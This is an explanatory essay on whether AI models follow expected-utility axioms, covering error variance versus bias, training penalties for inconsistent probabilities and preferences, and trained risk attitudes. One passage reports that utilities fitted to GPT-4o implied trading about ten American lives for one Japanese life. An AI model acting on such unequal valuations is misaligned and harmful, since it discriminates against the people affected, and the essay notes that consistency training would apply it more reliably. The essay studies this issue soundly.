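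This share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question also had a higher share than shorter ones. Within one model family, larger models had a lower share on easy questions and tended to have a higher share on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

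Variance's share of the error can rise even as a model's answers become less scattered. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, the share doubles from 25% to 50%. The measure also doesn't test expected utility theory, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score even if its choices violate independence. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could come to dominate if developers train models toward a poorly chosen target.

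The evidence only partially supports the premise that training makes AI consistent. Comparing models of different ability can't show that avoiding losses made the better ones more consistent. Forecasting provides more direct evidence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model to predict real events, its forecasts also became harder to exploit with combinations of bets, although the training didn't target this. This supports the premise for probabilities, but doesn't show whether similar training would make a model obey the independence axiom.

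### Training models to obey the axioms

Developers could also make models consistent on purpose. Andrews proposes using the axioms to score models and to penalize violations during training. He doesn't train a model, but he shows how to calculate the penalties from a model's answers without anyone deciding which answers are correct.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. Someone could bet against both at the model's odds, with 50 cents at stake in each bet. They would win 30 cents on one bet and lose 20 on the other whether or not it rained. That is a guaranteed profit of 10 cents per dollar staked, so the penalty is 0.10. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%, even if they are inaccurate. For example, a forecast for a desert that gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain has no penalty, although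 it is probably wrong.

To test preferences, Andrews suggests giving models budgets to spend at various prices. Samuelson's shopper would get a perfect score on one common measure of consistency, even though she contradicted herself over apples and bread, because her two baskets cost exactly the same in the first week. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random almost surely avoids this problem. A third test would check whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can explain a model's investments, as Savage's theory requires. Andrews knows of no study that has applied such a test to language models.

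Buchanan and Foster have shown that developers can train a model toward a chosen attitude to risk. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, toward two target values of β, one of them nearly risk-neutral, and its choices closely matched both targets.

Training of this kind makes a norm descriptive of the model's behavior. We could predict that a model will satisfy independence because its developer trained it to and checked the result, whether or not rationality requires independence. The prediction depends on how well the training worked, and may fail for choices unlike those the model was trained on. The model's choices also couldn't count as evidence for the norm. Andrews notes that some people consider it reasonable to prefer known odds to unknown ones. A developer who trains this preference away has taken Savage's side in the dispute over Ellsberg's urn, and can't cite the model's choices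 to show that Savage was right.

These results support the premise that developers can make AI more consistent, though not that they will choose to. There is less evidence for the other premises. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues showing that inconsistent models can be exploited through bets and trades, but we would need to know whether owners respond to such losses by making their models' preferences consistent. None of these studies tests whether models will correct inconsistencies in their own preferences when given the chance.

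A model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible aims. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. No axiom forbids this exchange rate, and a penalty for inconsistency would not correct it. If the model acted on these utilities, making it more consistent would make it apply the rate more reliably.

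It can also be hard to tell what a consistent model's aims are. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) shows that a realistic number of choices can reveal how closely a model follows expected utility but still leave its beliefs and utilities hard to separate. For example, two models might flag the same insurance claims for investigation, one because it assigns a high probability to fraud and the other because it assigns a very high utility to catching it. If both receive evidence that fraud is rare, the first may stop flagging the claims while the second continues.
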